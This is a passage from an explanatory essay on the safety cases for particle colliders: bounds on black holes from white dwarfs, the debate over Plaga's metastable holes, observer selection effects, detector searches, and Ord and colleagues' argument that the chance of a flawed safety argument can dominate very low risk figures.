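| 1, strongly warped | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years, depending on the hole's mass | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

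The times in the first two rows are long by human standards, but Giddings and Mangano did not consider them reassuring. Destroying the planet in 50,000 years would still be a catastrophe, and nobody would notice anything for most of that time. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, had calculated a far shorter time, little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. CERN gave no formal answer but asked Hermann Nicolai, a gravitational physicist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to comment, and he called the argument invalid and inconsistent.

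### White dwarfs and neutron stars

To rule out the faster cases, Giddings and Mangano looked for objects dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, has about the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth. They calculated that a white dwarf of at least one solar mass would stop the relevant black holes, although if there are three extra dimensions, stopping the heaviest ones would take about 1.1 solar masses.

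For the same crossover, matter flows into a black hole about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. By that ratio, a hole that would take five billion years to consume the Earth would consume a white dwarf in less than 300,000 years. The paper concluded that the survival of old white dwarfs rules out stable holes with a crossover above about 15 ångströms. Holes with a crossover below 200 ångströms would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, so both arguments apply between 15 and 200 ångströms.

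A white dwarf counts as evidence only if cosmic rays can hit it hard enough. Cosmic rays radiate away much of their energy in a strong magnetic field before they reach the star, so Giddings and Mangano needed heavy, old white dwarfs with weak fields. They listed eight, four at least a billion years old and four about 100 million years old or somewhat more. Another measurement had given a lower mass for one of the billion-year-old stars, but the argument does not depend on any single star. The production rates also leave a wide margin. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, which would produce the fewest black holes, a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.

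Neutron stars are far denser and can stop any of these holes, but their magnetic fields are also far stronger. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral holes, some of which would reach the neutron star unaffected by its field. This argument works well if many cosmic rays are protons, but poorly if nearly all are heavy nuclei. Cosmic neutrinos, which have no charge, should also make holes directly on neutron stars, but in 2008 nobody had measured enough of them at these energies to be sure. Because of these uncertainties, Giddings and Mangano relied more on white dwarfs.

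### What CERN's reviewers concluded

The 2008 safety group took most of its argument about black holes from this paper. Ellis and colleagues concluded that all known theories exclude stable, neutral black holes, and that even if such holes could exist, the survival of stars rules out any that would grow fast enough to matter before the solar system's natural end.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation once experts had questioned it, and adopted new arguments with the same confidence as the old. He is right that the arguments changed, and that the 1999 assurance had been badly wrong about what colliders could do. But the 2008 report still gives evaporation through Hawking radiation as the expected fate of any black hole. It then adds arguments that do not depend on evaporation, which is a reasonable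 response to the objection that nobody has observed the effect.

His earlier complaint, in *The Black Hole Case*, that the report overstated its source has more force. Early in the report, Ellis and colleagues wrote that nature had already run the LHC's programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, "and the planet still exists". But Giddings and Mangano had explained that the Earth cannot stop neutral black holes produced this way, so these collisions prove nothing about the case that worried people most. The report does mention the difference in speed in its discussion of black holes, but a reader who stopped at the earlier passage would be left with an argument that Ellis and colleagues knew was incomplete.

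### Plaga's slowly evaporating black holes

Giddings and Mangano first considered black holes that evaporate instantly and black holes that never evaporate. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist in Bonn, proposed an intermediate case in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He borrowed a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate much more weakly than Hawking predicted, but radiate more strongly as they gain mass.

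In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then it gives off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equal to a 12-megaton bomb every second, and the pressure of this radiation holds back the surrounding matter. The hole stops growing and takes in only as much mass as it radiates away, about 17,000 tonnes of rock a year. The energy released would ruin the Earth's surface. In a white dwarf, the same hole would add less than a millionth of the Sun's brightness, and the star would survive for far longer than the present age of the universe, so if Plaga was right, the existence of old white dwarfs was not evidence that such holes would be safe on Earth.

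Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied within weeks that his power figure was too high by a factor of 10²³. The standard radiation from a black hole depends on its radius:

power ≈ 10⁻⁴*ħc*²/*R*ₕ²

Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, *c* is the speed of light and *R*ₕ is the radius of the hole. Plaga's hole had a radius of 10⁻⁷ metres, so it would radiate about a tenth of a microwatt. They argued that he had used a formula based on the relation between mass and radius in ordinary gravity, where a one-kilogram hole is vastly smaller and therefore hotter. This enormously strengthened the radiation that his scenario was supposed to weaken.

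In a 2009 revision, Plaga replied that he had not made this mistake. He wrote that he had taken the formula from Casadio and Harms, and that his critics were assuming the standard theory he had set out to replace. The difficulty remains, because Plaga himself describes the radiation in his scenario as weaker than in the standard treatment, yet for his one-kilogram hole it is 10²³ times stronger. A hole with the standard output would radiate too weakly to hold back the inflow of matter. It would keep growing, and white dwarfs would then be evidence against it after all.

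Giddings and Mangano also thought it implausible that the model would differ much from Hawking's for holes this large. Casadio and Harms had altered the theory by keeping the total energy of the hole and its radiation fixed. That matters when a single emitted particle takes away a good part of the hole's mass. From a one-kilogram hole of Plaga's size, each particle would take a fraction of an electronvolt, a negligible share of the mass. Casadio, Harms and a colleague studied the question in 2009 and argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that they had reached this result by assuming that a certain mass in their model was below 10,000 kilograms, although experiments allowed it to be larger. He seems to have found a real gap in their argument, but that does not make his own power figure correct.

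Plaga had a second objection, which the reply did not address. Giddings and Mangano had considered only holes with at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because below that nobody can calculate reliably how a hole behaves. Lighter holes might still form and, if they scattered less than expected, might pass through white dwarfs as easily as neutral holes pass through the Earth. This objection is better than the first because it needs no new formula and relies only on the limits of the existing ones. It leaves open only a narrow danger, since the hole would have to interact very little while crossing a white dwarf at high speed but absorb matter readily once it came to rest in the Earth. Plaga asked CERN to raise the collision energy in small steps and check for signs of trouble before each increase, which would have given some protection against the holes described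 in either objection.

### How independent the layers are

The 2008 report gives no probability for a black hole disaster. It does estimate a chance of 10⁻¹³ that heat-driven processes in the LHC's lead collisions would ever make an ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons, and it uses this figure as an upper limit on the chance of making a strangelet. Mangano, who argued for the LHC's safety at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, gave a bolder estimate in speech, putting the chance of disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

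No calculation in the paper or the report leads to that figure. If three independent layers were equally likely to fail, each would need a failure probability of about one in 20 trillion for the probability of all three failing to be 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an unnoticed mistake in an argument about how matter behaves in conditions that no experiment has reached is surely larger than that. The figure makes sense only as a way of expressing how unlikely the disaster looks if the physics is right.

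The layers are not independent, but some of the links between them strengthen the overall case. If the decay argument fails, the charge argument becomes more likely to hold, because decay and loss of charge rest on similar quantum principles. If those principles are wrong, black holes may not evaporate, but they will probably keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and Sun is then evidence that they are harmless. Faster growth would likewise weaken one argument and strengthen another. Suppose that black holes grow a hundred times faster than Giddings and Mangano calculated. Slow growth would then protect the Earth only up to a crossover of 2 ångströms instead of 200. But black holes would also destroy white dwarfs a hundred times sooner, so the survival of white dwarfs would exclude crossovers down to about 0.15 ångströms, and the two ranges would still overlap.

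Other links between the layers weaken the overall argument. Every argument after the one from decay assumes that cosmic rays make the same black holes as the LHC, and the white dwarf argument also assumes that physicists can calculate how such a black hole slows down. Plaga's second objection challenges the assumption about slowing. If that assumption fails and space has only one or two relevant extra dimensions, the slow-growth argument cannot replace the white dwarf argument. Both of his objections also concern a kind of black hole that the safety analysis had left out. Adding layers does not fix that omission, because each layer was designed for the same list of possibilities.

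The people involved were not independent either. Mangano co-wrote the main paper and belonged to the group that relied on it, and CERN had already approved a visiting position for Giddings. Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker reached the same conclusion in 2008, but by similar arguments. In 2010 Ellis told Physics World that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion", although he thought physicists had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. Johnson takes this as a sign that the reviewers worked towards a result. Ellis may only have meant that the cosmic-ray argument always turns out to work. Still, reviewers who expect the argument to work are less likely to search hard for a case in which it fails.

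Some layers would also carry over better than others to a more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the LHC's energy, and looked at further ways in which nature might make such holes. They reported ruling out charged stable black holes. Giddings and Mangano had found that the Sun can stop charged holes at such energies, but neutral holes of 14 TeV were already close to the limit of what some white dwarfs can stop.

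## What survival does and does not prove

The Earth has survived about 4.5 billion years of constant bombardment by cosmic rays. This suggests that planet-destroying accidents are very rare, but evidence from our own survival is much weaker than it seems. The rest of the visible universe provides good evidence. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic rays hitting stars have already produced the equivalent of 10³¹ complete LHC programmes, and add about 3 × 10¹³ more every second, with no sign of large-scale harm.

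Suppose that a natural event destroys any given planet once per 100 million years on average. In 4.5 billion years a planet should meet 45 such events, and its chance of escaping them all is e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. But the visible universe contains about 10²² stars, and if each had one planet of the Earth's age, about 300 of those planets would still exist. Everyone in that universe would live on a surviving planet and find no such event in its past. People in a perfectly safe universe would find the same, so we cannot tell from the Earth's survival alone which kind of universe we live in. This bias, called an observer selection effect, arises because only places that escaped destruction contain anyone to collect evidence.

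The astronomer Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, put the effect into a formula. Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and *Q* the chance that the line of life leading to today's observers survives it. Someone alive today should then believe that it happened with probability

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

which is never more than *P*. Ćirković's example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the formula gives 9 per cent, so people who took their own past as typical would underestimate the danger 5.5 times. As *Q* approaches zero, the underestimate grows without limit. He accused Hut and Rees of overlooking this when they inferred from cosmic-ray collisions that the vacuum was safe.

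The strength of the bias depends on how people should reason from their own existence. A safe universe contains far more observers than a dangerous one. If people reason as though they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, they should suspect that they live in a safe universe, and their survival counts as evidence of safety. If they reason as though a universe was picked at random first, and then an observer inside it, their survival is not evidence either way. *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds that selection effects tend to arise only when the universe is picked first. It also argues that favouring theories with more observers gives wrong answers when the theories cannot both be true, as with two different catastrophe rates.

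### Evidence from other planets and stars

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. Their simplest remedy was to consider only bodies whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth. If another planet had turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, its gravity would still disturb the orbits of the others, and astronomers would have noticed the unseen mass. The seven planets besides Earth have together lasted about 32 billion years. If all planets run the same risk, the arithmetic used for the valve that never stuck limits the rate to about one catastrophe per planet in 11 billion years, at 95 per cent confidence.

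Tegmark and Bostrom objected that the destruction of a neighbouring planet might also have destroyed the Earth, for example by throwing out strangelets. Heat could have had the same effect, which is a problem for the Brookhaven reviewers' use of the Moon as evidence. If the Moon had turned into strange matter and released, as heat and light, even a hundredth of the energy per kilogram that Dar and colleagues calculated for a star, the Earth would have received as much energy as the Sun supplies in some 46 million years. Unless the conversion was extremely slow, nobody would have survived to observe the Moon's loss.

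The survival of distant bodies is not subject to this bias, because people on Earth would have lived to see them destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom cited planets around other stars, which cannot have imploded because astronomers detect them passing in front of their stars, and stars more than ten billion years old, which would capture dangerous particles more easily than planets do. The supernova argument about strangelets and the white dwarf argument about black holes also avoid the bias. The LHC reviewers' argument about charged black holes does not, because it relies on the survival of the Earth and the Sun, and no one could have outlived either. Citing other stars like the Sun fixes this, since they would have trapped the same black holes and are still shining.

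Vacuum decay is the exception, because nobody could see a bubble destroy a distant region before it destroyed them. Any surviving observer would therefore see an intact universe, however often bubbles form. Ellis and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2008 that the universe's continued existence means cosmic rays do not make such bubbles.

### What the Earth's late formation can show

Tegmark and Bostrom dealt with vacuum decay by asking when the Earth formed. If catastrophes have been sterilising regions of space at a steady rate since the Big Bang, with an average interval of *τ*, the chance that a region has lasted until time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). When *τ* is short, few regions last long, and most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate *f*(*t*) of when habitable planets form and multiplied it by the chance of survival,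 which gives the formation dates that observers should see:

*f**(*t*) ∝ *f*(*t*) e^(−*t*/*τ*)

They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *τ* were one billion years, a planet that formed then would be only about one-sixtieth as likely to have escaped as one that formed 4.1 billion years earlier. The two authors concluded that *τ* is more than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent, so such natural catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, nature would trigger the feared disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, so they divided by a thousand to get an upper bound of 10⁻¹² per year on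 the risk from accelerators. They warned that their method does not cover dangers that exist only because of technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

They thanked Adrian Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier version, but he thought the published argument still contained a fundamental error. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) pointed out that if catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting its first 4.5 billion years is the same whenever it formed. In that case, we cannot infer anything about the rate from the Earth's late formation. The factor e^(−*t*/*τ*) is correct only if catastrophes prevent future planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones.

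Most of the proposed dangers would not stop a planet from forming later. A strangelet or black hole that arrived before the solar system existed would probably not have stayed nearby, and an asteroid cannot hit a planet that has yet to form. Kent was right to reject Tegmark and Bostrom's claim that the Earth's formation date limits all the risks at once. But his examples do not include vacuum decay, which would leave no ordinary matter to form a planet. The argument from the formation date therefore still works for vacuum decay, the one danger that no other observation can test. For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom had separate evidence from planets and stars.

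Kent also objected to the division by a thousand. He noted that under sufficiently conservative assumptions, which Jaffe and colleagues had described, the accelerator risk is only known to be less than a tenth of the natural one. That would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. A bound of 10⁻¹² requires showing that the chance of those assumptions being true is small compared with 10⁻¹², and neither paper had shown this.

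For vacuum decay, however, the ratio of natural to collider collisions is far higher than a thousand. The Brookhaven reviewers' count of 10³⁷ natural collisions between very heavy nuclei averages roughly 10²⁷ a year, against about 2 × 10¹⁰ a year in the collider. If natural vacuum decay happens at most once per billion years, the collider's annual risk is at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Counting survival as ordinary evidence gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁷, so correcting for the selection effect weakens the bound only about tenfold. Critics had found a real mistake in the original argument, but correcting it makes little practical difference if the reviewers were right about how common heavy nuclei are in cosmic rays.

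### The record since the experiments went ahead

The selection effect also applies to past experiments. Nobody would survive to study an experiment that destroyed the Earth, so anyone who studies Trinity and the two colliders will find three safe outcomes, whatever the risks were.

Governments have carried out about two thousand nuclear tests since 1945, roughly a quarter of them in the atmosphere. Whether air can burn depends on the properties of nitrogen, which do not change between tests, so the tests are not independent trials. Repeating an explosion of the same size adds very little evidence, while a bigger bomb adds more because it heats a larger region. Checking for partial burning would give better evidence than survival alone. If air were close to igniting, a large explosion would burn some of the nitrogen around it and release unexpected energy, which people would survive to measure.

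The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, when two beams of oxygen nuclei collided for the last time, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Its 25th and final run produced 40 billion snapshots of the matter that gold collisions create. Dunlop and Fischer (2026) report in *The many lives of RHIC* that workers are now dismantling one of its two rings to make way for a machine that will collide electrons with nuclei.

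Even someone who ignored the selection effect would learn little about the risk from these 25 years. If the collider had made only the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions its designers first planned, its safe record would limit the chance of disaster to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per collision, at 95 per cent confidence. Before the machine started, the supernova argument had given a bound of 10⁻¹⁹, a hundred million times lower.

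The collider's builders expected the collisions to produce a gas of weakly interacting quarks and gluons (the particles that bind quarks together), but Dunlop and Fischer recount that the matter behaved as a nearly perfect liquid, with almost no internal friction. Physicists had misjudged an important property of the matter they were about to make, though the mistake was harmless. The same experiments strengthened the safety case on strangelets. They measured how often collisions produced particles containing strange quarks, and Ellis and colleagues found that the results fitted a simple model based on temperature and the density of protons and neutrons. This density is lower at the LHC, so the model predicts even fewer strangelets there.

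The LHC's years of safe running are still weaker evidence against dangerous black holes, because even the fastest-growing ones that Giddings and Mangano considered would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. The collider's record does count against Rössler's figure of about five years, since it was already running at 13 of its planned 14 TeV in 2016. A disaster that took five years would also produce warning signs while people were still alive to see them.

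### What the detectors found

Detector searches largely avoid the selection effect because most strangelets and black holes, if they exist, should be harmless. If a collision had made a harmless one, people would still be alive to find it in the data.

Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for strangelets in Brookhaven collision data from 2004 (*Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*). Their detectors were 18 metres from the collision point, almost directly in line with the beams. Magnets in front of the detectors deflected ordinary charged fragments, but a strangelet would be so heavy for its charge that it would travel nearly straight on. Loose neutrons would also get through, but they would arrive spread out, while a strangelet would deposit all its energy around one point. The team examined 61 million gold collisions from the most head-on 4 per cent and found no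 candidates.

From this they set upper limits of between a few in a million and about one in ten million per head-on collision. Of the 200 billion collisions first planned, about 8 billion would be this close to head-on, so even under the lowest limit the collider could have made about 800 strangelets over its lifetime without contradicting the result. For the same reason, Jaffe and colleagues had declined to treat earlier searches as proof of safety.

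Extensive searches elsewhere have found no definitive evidence of strangelets either, according to *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025). They include the PAMELA experiment's search of cosmic rays from 2006 to 2009. At the LHC, physicists built a detector called CASTOR partly to look for strangelets. *The very forward CASTOR calorimeter of the CMS experiment* (2020) explains that the detector sits where protons and neutrons from the original nuclei are most plentiful, which is also where strangelets would be most likely to form.

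The LHC's searches for black holes have been more extensive. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) examined collisions from 2016 to 2018 for the burst of energetic particles that an evaporating black hole would produce. The data correspond to roughly 10¹⁶ proton collisions, about a tenth of what Ellis and colleagues expected each large detector to see over the whole programme. CMS found no excess of such events and excluded black holes with masses below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model.

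The ATLAS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*, looked for black holes with lower masses relative to the energy at which gravity becomes strong. These should break up into two particles instead of evaporating into many. Plaga had complained that the safety analysis left out this range. ATLAS found none in collisions from 2022 to 2024, and its limits reach 9.4 TeV. The LHC's collision energy had risen from 13 to 13.6 TeV by then, which in these models makes the heaviest detectable black holes up to about ten times more common.

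Both searches mostly look for particles from black holes that decay, which would be harmless, while the disaster scenario requires one that does not decay. CMS included a model in which a black hole sheds much of its energy and leaves a stable remnant, but the limits are weaker because the remnant carries away some energy undetected. A neutral black hole that never radiated could escape these searches. *Prospects for detecting charged long-lived BSM particles at MoEDAL-MAPP experiment* (2025) describes a smaller LHC detector that also looks for black hole remnants. Its plastic sheets record the tracks of strongly ionising particles, so it would not detect a neutral remnant either.

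The LHC increased its collision energy in stages. CMS has searched for black holes at 7, 8 and 13 TeV, so its physicists could check each range before the next increase. Plaga had asked for a similar gradual approach, although engineering determined the timing of the increases. A search at one energy cannot show that the next is safe, but it can provide a warning if harmless black holes appear first.

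### Judging the decision by its outcome

Suppose that before Trinity one physicist had put the chance of disaster at three in a million and another had put it at 10 per cent, the figures later attributed to Compton and Fermi. Even the pessimist would have given a safe test a 90 per cent chance. Someone who found the two equally credible beforehand should therefore favour the optimist only slightly afterwards, by 53 per cent to 47. If the selection effect means that survival is not evidence, the odds should stay even.

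Three safe experiments are not much stronger evidence of safety than one. If each had carried an independent 10 per cent risk, all three would still have ended safely 73 per cent of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of safe outcomes would fall below 5 per cent only with 29 such experiments. A forecaster can earn trust by being right repeatedly, but only if people would have been able to see the failures.

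Whether the decision to go ahead was sound is a separate question, which depends on what people knew, or could have found out, at the time. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still made a bad decision. Later discoveries can show that a conclusion was correct, but they don't improve the evidence people had when they reached it. When physicists at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they gave later bomb tests a better justification than Trinity had.

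If CERN had started the LHC based on its 2003 report, whose only argument about black holes was that they would evaporate through Hawking radiation, the collider would have run just as safely as it has since 2008. So we cannot tell from its record whether the extra arguments made in 2008 were necessary.

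## The record of error in safety arguments

The safe outcomes at Trinity, Brookhaven and CERN are weak evidence that the physicists' arguments were sound. It may be more useful to ask how often careful scientific arguments turn out to be wrong. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, asked this about safety reports in 2008, the year the LHC started. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg concluded that when a report gives a very low probability of disaster, the chance of a mistake in its argument can matter far more than the figure.

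### What a report's figure leaves out

Suppose physicists report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. That is the probability if their argument is sound, and anyone deciding whether to go ahead must also allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The report contains only P(X|A). P(not A) is the chance that the argument has failed, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it has.

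In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of argument failure. With the same two assumptions, the correction makes no practical difference to higher estimates:

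| Figure in the report | Corrected figure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | just under 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Once the report's figure for the probability of disaster is far below one in a million, lowering it further hardly changes the overall risk estimate. Even ruling out disaster only sets P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, to zero. The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed remains the same. Johnson reports that Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, said in 2007 that the laboratory told its officials to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small. On these assumptions, the change of wording does not change the risk.

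Mangano's figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ for the LHC also depends on an argument being sound. According to a footnote in Johnson, the figure is the chance that one white dwarf of a certain kind would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, not the chance of a disaster. It therefore measures how strongly the star's survival counts against the danger, provided physicists are right about how such a star captures and feeds a black hole.

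If a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, doubt about its argument pushes the overall estimate up, because almost any plausible value of P(X|not A) will be higher. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should bring the estimate down. If the report puts the risk at 50 per cent, doubt could be as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

### Theory, model and calculation

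Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition, the theory included the quantum mechanics of tunnelling and the physics of X-ray emission. The model was a flat front burning through nitrogen with a cross section of 2 barns. The calculations turned these into a lowest safety factor of 1.6. The argument is sound only if all three parts hold:

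P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Here T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations contain no mistakes. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's laws, for example, are adequate for many purposes but not for calculating the orbit of an electron in an atom. P(C) is not conditional on T or M because arithmetic can be right or wrong whatever the theory.

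Risk analysts commonly distinguish doubts about a model from doubts about its inputs. Ord and colleagues thought this left out both arithmetic mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. They also warned that cautious assumptions are not enough. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed a generous cross section, which protected them against having the wrong number for a known reaction but not against overlooking a more dangerous reaction.

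Nobody keeps statistics on slips in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used hospital data. Studies of drug charts had found errors in between 1.2 and 31 per cent of cases, with a median of about 5 per cent. Between 15 and 40 per cent of these errors were wrong doses, so staff got the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on it. Physicists have more time to check and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubted that their error rate was many orders of magnitude lower. They suggested a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

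They also cited a finding that about 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. Johnson repeats this as one in ten articles, but the figure refers to individual results, and an article can contain many. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* gives both rates for 16,695 articles. About 10 per cent of the p-values (figures for how easily chance alone could produce a result) did not match the statistics reported with them, and half of the articles contained at least one mismatch. Errors large enough to change whether a result counted as statistically significant affected 1.4 per cent of the p-values and 13 per cent of the articles. A long safety argument likewise has many steps at which an error can occur.

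Ord and colleagues estimated how often whole papers fail by looking at how often journals retract them. The raw rate in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, was about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

Retractions have since become much more common. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* gives an average of about 11 in 10,000 across disciplines for 2000 to 2024. This seems to confirm the lower end of the model's range, but many of these retractions may be due to fraud. Ord and colleagues cite *Retractions in the research literature*, which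 found that 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional errors. But *A systematic review of ENT retractions* attributes 72 per cent of retractions in ear, nose and throat research to misconduct, and cites a figure of 77 per cent for biomedical papers. If misconduct accounts for a similar share in other fields, no more than about 3 papers in 10,000 are retracted for honest mistakes. Journals also fail to retract many flawed papers, so the true rate of serious mistakes is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

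Ord and colleagues had only historical examples of failures of theory, which show that such failures happen but not how often. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Ord and colleagues class his mistake as a failure of theory because he did not know about radioactive decay, which heats the interior. But his model was weak too. The engineer John Perry pointed out in 1895, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily through its deep interior than through surface rock. A critic could therefore find a serious weakness in the argument without knowing what physics was missing.

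### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, compared with a prediction of 4 to 8 according to Ord and colleagues, or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The laboratory reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues chose the test as their main example of model failure because the designers were physicists who knew the stakes were high.

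They say the designers understood the theory of "alpha decay" but neglected the decay of lithium-7, which then supplied most of the bomb's energy. Their physics is wrong. Lithium-7 is stable, so it does not decay, but a fast neutron can break it into an alpha particle, a slower neutron and a nucleus of tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen used in bombs. This reaction absorbs energy, but it can still strengthen an explosion because the tritium fuses readily with the deuterium in the fuel. The rarer isotope lithium-6 also produces tritium, but it releases energy when it does so and reacts with slow neutrons as well as fast ones, which made it the more attractive fuel.

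American scientists knew about the lithium-7 reaction before the Bravo test. In March 1953 the GAC (1953), a committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, discussed how much lithium-6 would be needed for bombs. Willard Libby, a chemist on the committee, pointed out that lithium-7 would also make tritium and said the government should measure the cross sections before building a $150 million plant to produce lithium-6. The cross sections were still poorly known a year later. A paper published on the day of the test estimated a cross section of 0.05 barns for one version of the reaction, about a sixth of the modern value for the whole reaction.

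Many histories have therefore blamed lithium-7 for the extra yield, but Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where both men work, show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore checked this with their own programs and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect the original calculations had other flaws, perhaps in the data on how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they say the real reason may never be fully understood.

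Bravo is still good evidence that expert physicists can be wrong by a factor of two when lives depend on the answer. But without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether the model, its input data or the calculations were wrong. An error of that size would have exceeded the lowest safety factor in the 1946 ignition report, which was 1.6, but it would have made no practical difference to the separate argument that heating enough air would take about 150 million Trinity bombs.

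### The colliders' margins for error

Dar and colleagues' supernova argument about strangelets gave an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the chance of disaster in each year that Brookhaven's collider ran. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in it. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

This is 0.3 per cent, or about 1.5 million times the bound. It is the chance of a mistake, not of a disaster. But if even one mistaken argument in a million corresponded to a year in which the collider destroyed the Earth, the risk from mistaken arguments alone would exceed the bound. Ord and colleagues also noted that the collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety case for the observer selection effect.

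For the LHC, they worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths, the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. They chose a limit of 1,000 as an illustration and took the world's population as 6.5 billion. The two terms for argument failure must then satisfy

P(X|not A) P(not A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

If the chance of argument failure is one in 10,000, which they considered very optimistic, the chance of disaster after a failure must be no more than about one in 650. If one such argument in 1,000 fails, that chance must be no more than about one in 6,500. They could find no plausible set of numbers that met the limit without much further argument. They concluded that CERN's 2008 safety report should not be the last word, but not that the LHC was dangerous. They wanted a group including people from outside theoretical physics to work on the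 missing terms.

### Which mistakes matter

Error rates from hospitals and medical journals may not apply to physicists. Ord and colleagues concede that the hard sciences may make fewer mistakes. The LHC itself provides some evidence, though it concerns the engineering. Johnson recounts that a magnet assembly burst during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said its engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it too. The following year, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. Physicists and engineers evidently overlook elementary problems, even after repeated reviews. A test exposed the weak magnet before the collider started, but no one could have safely tested whether a black hole would consume the Earth.

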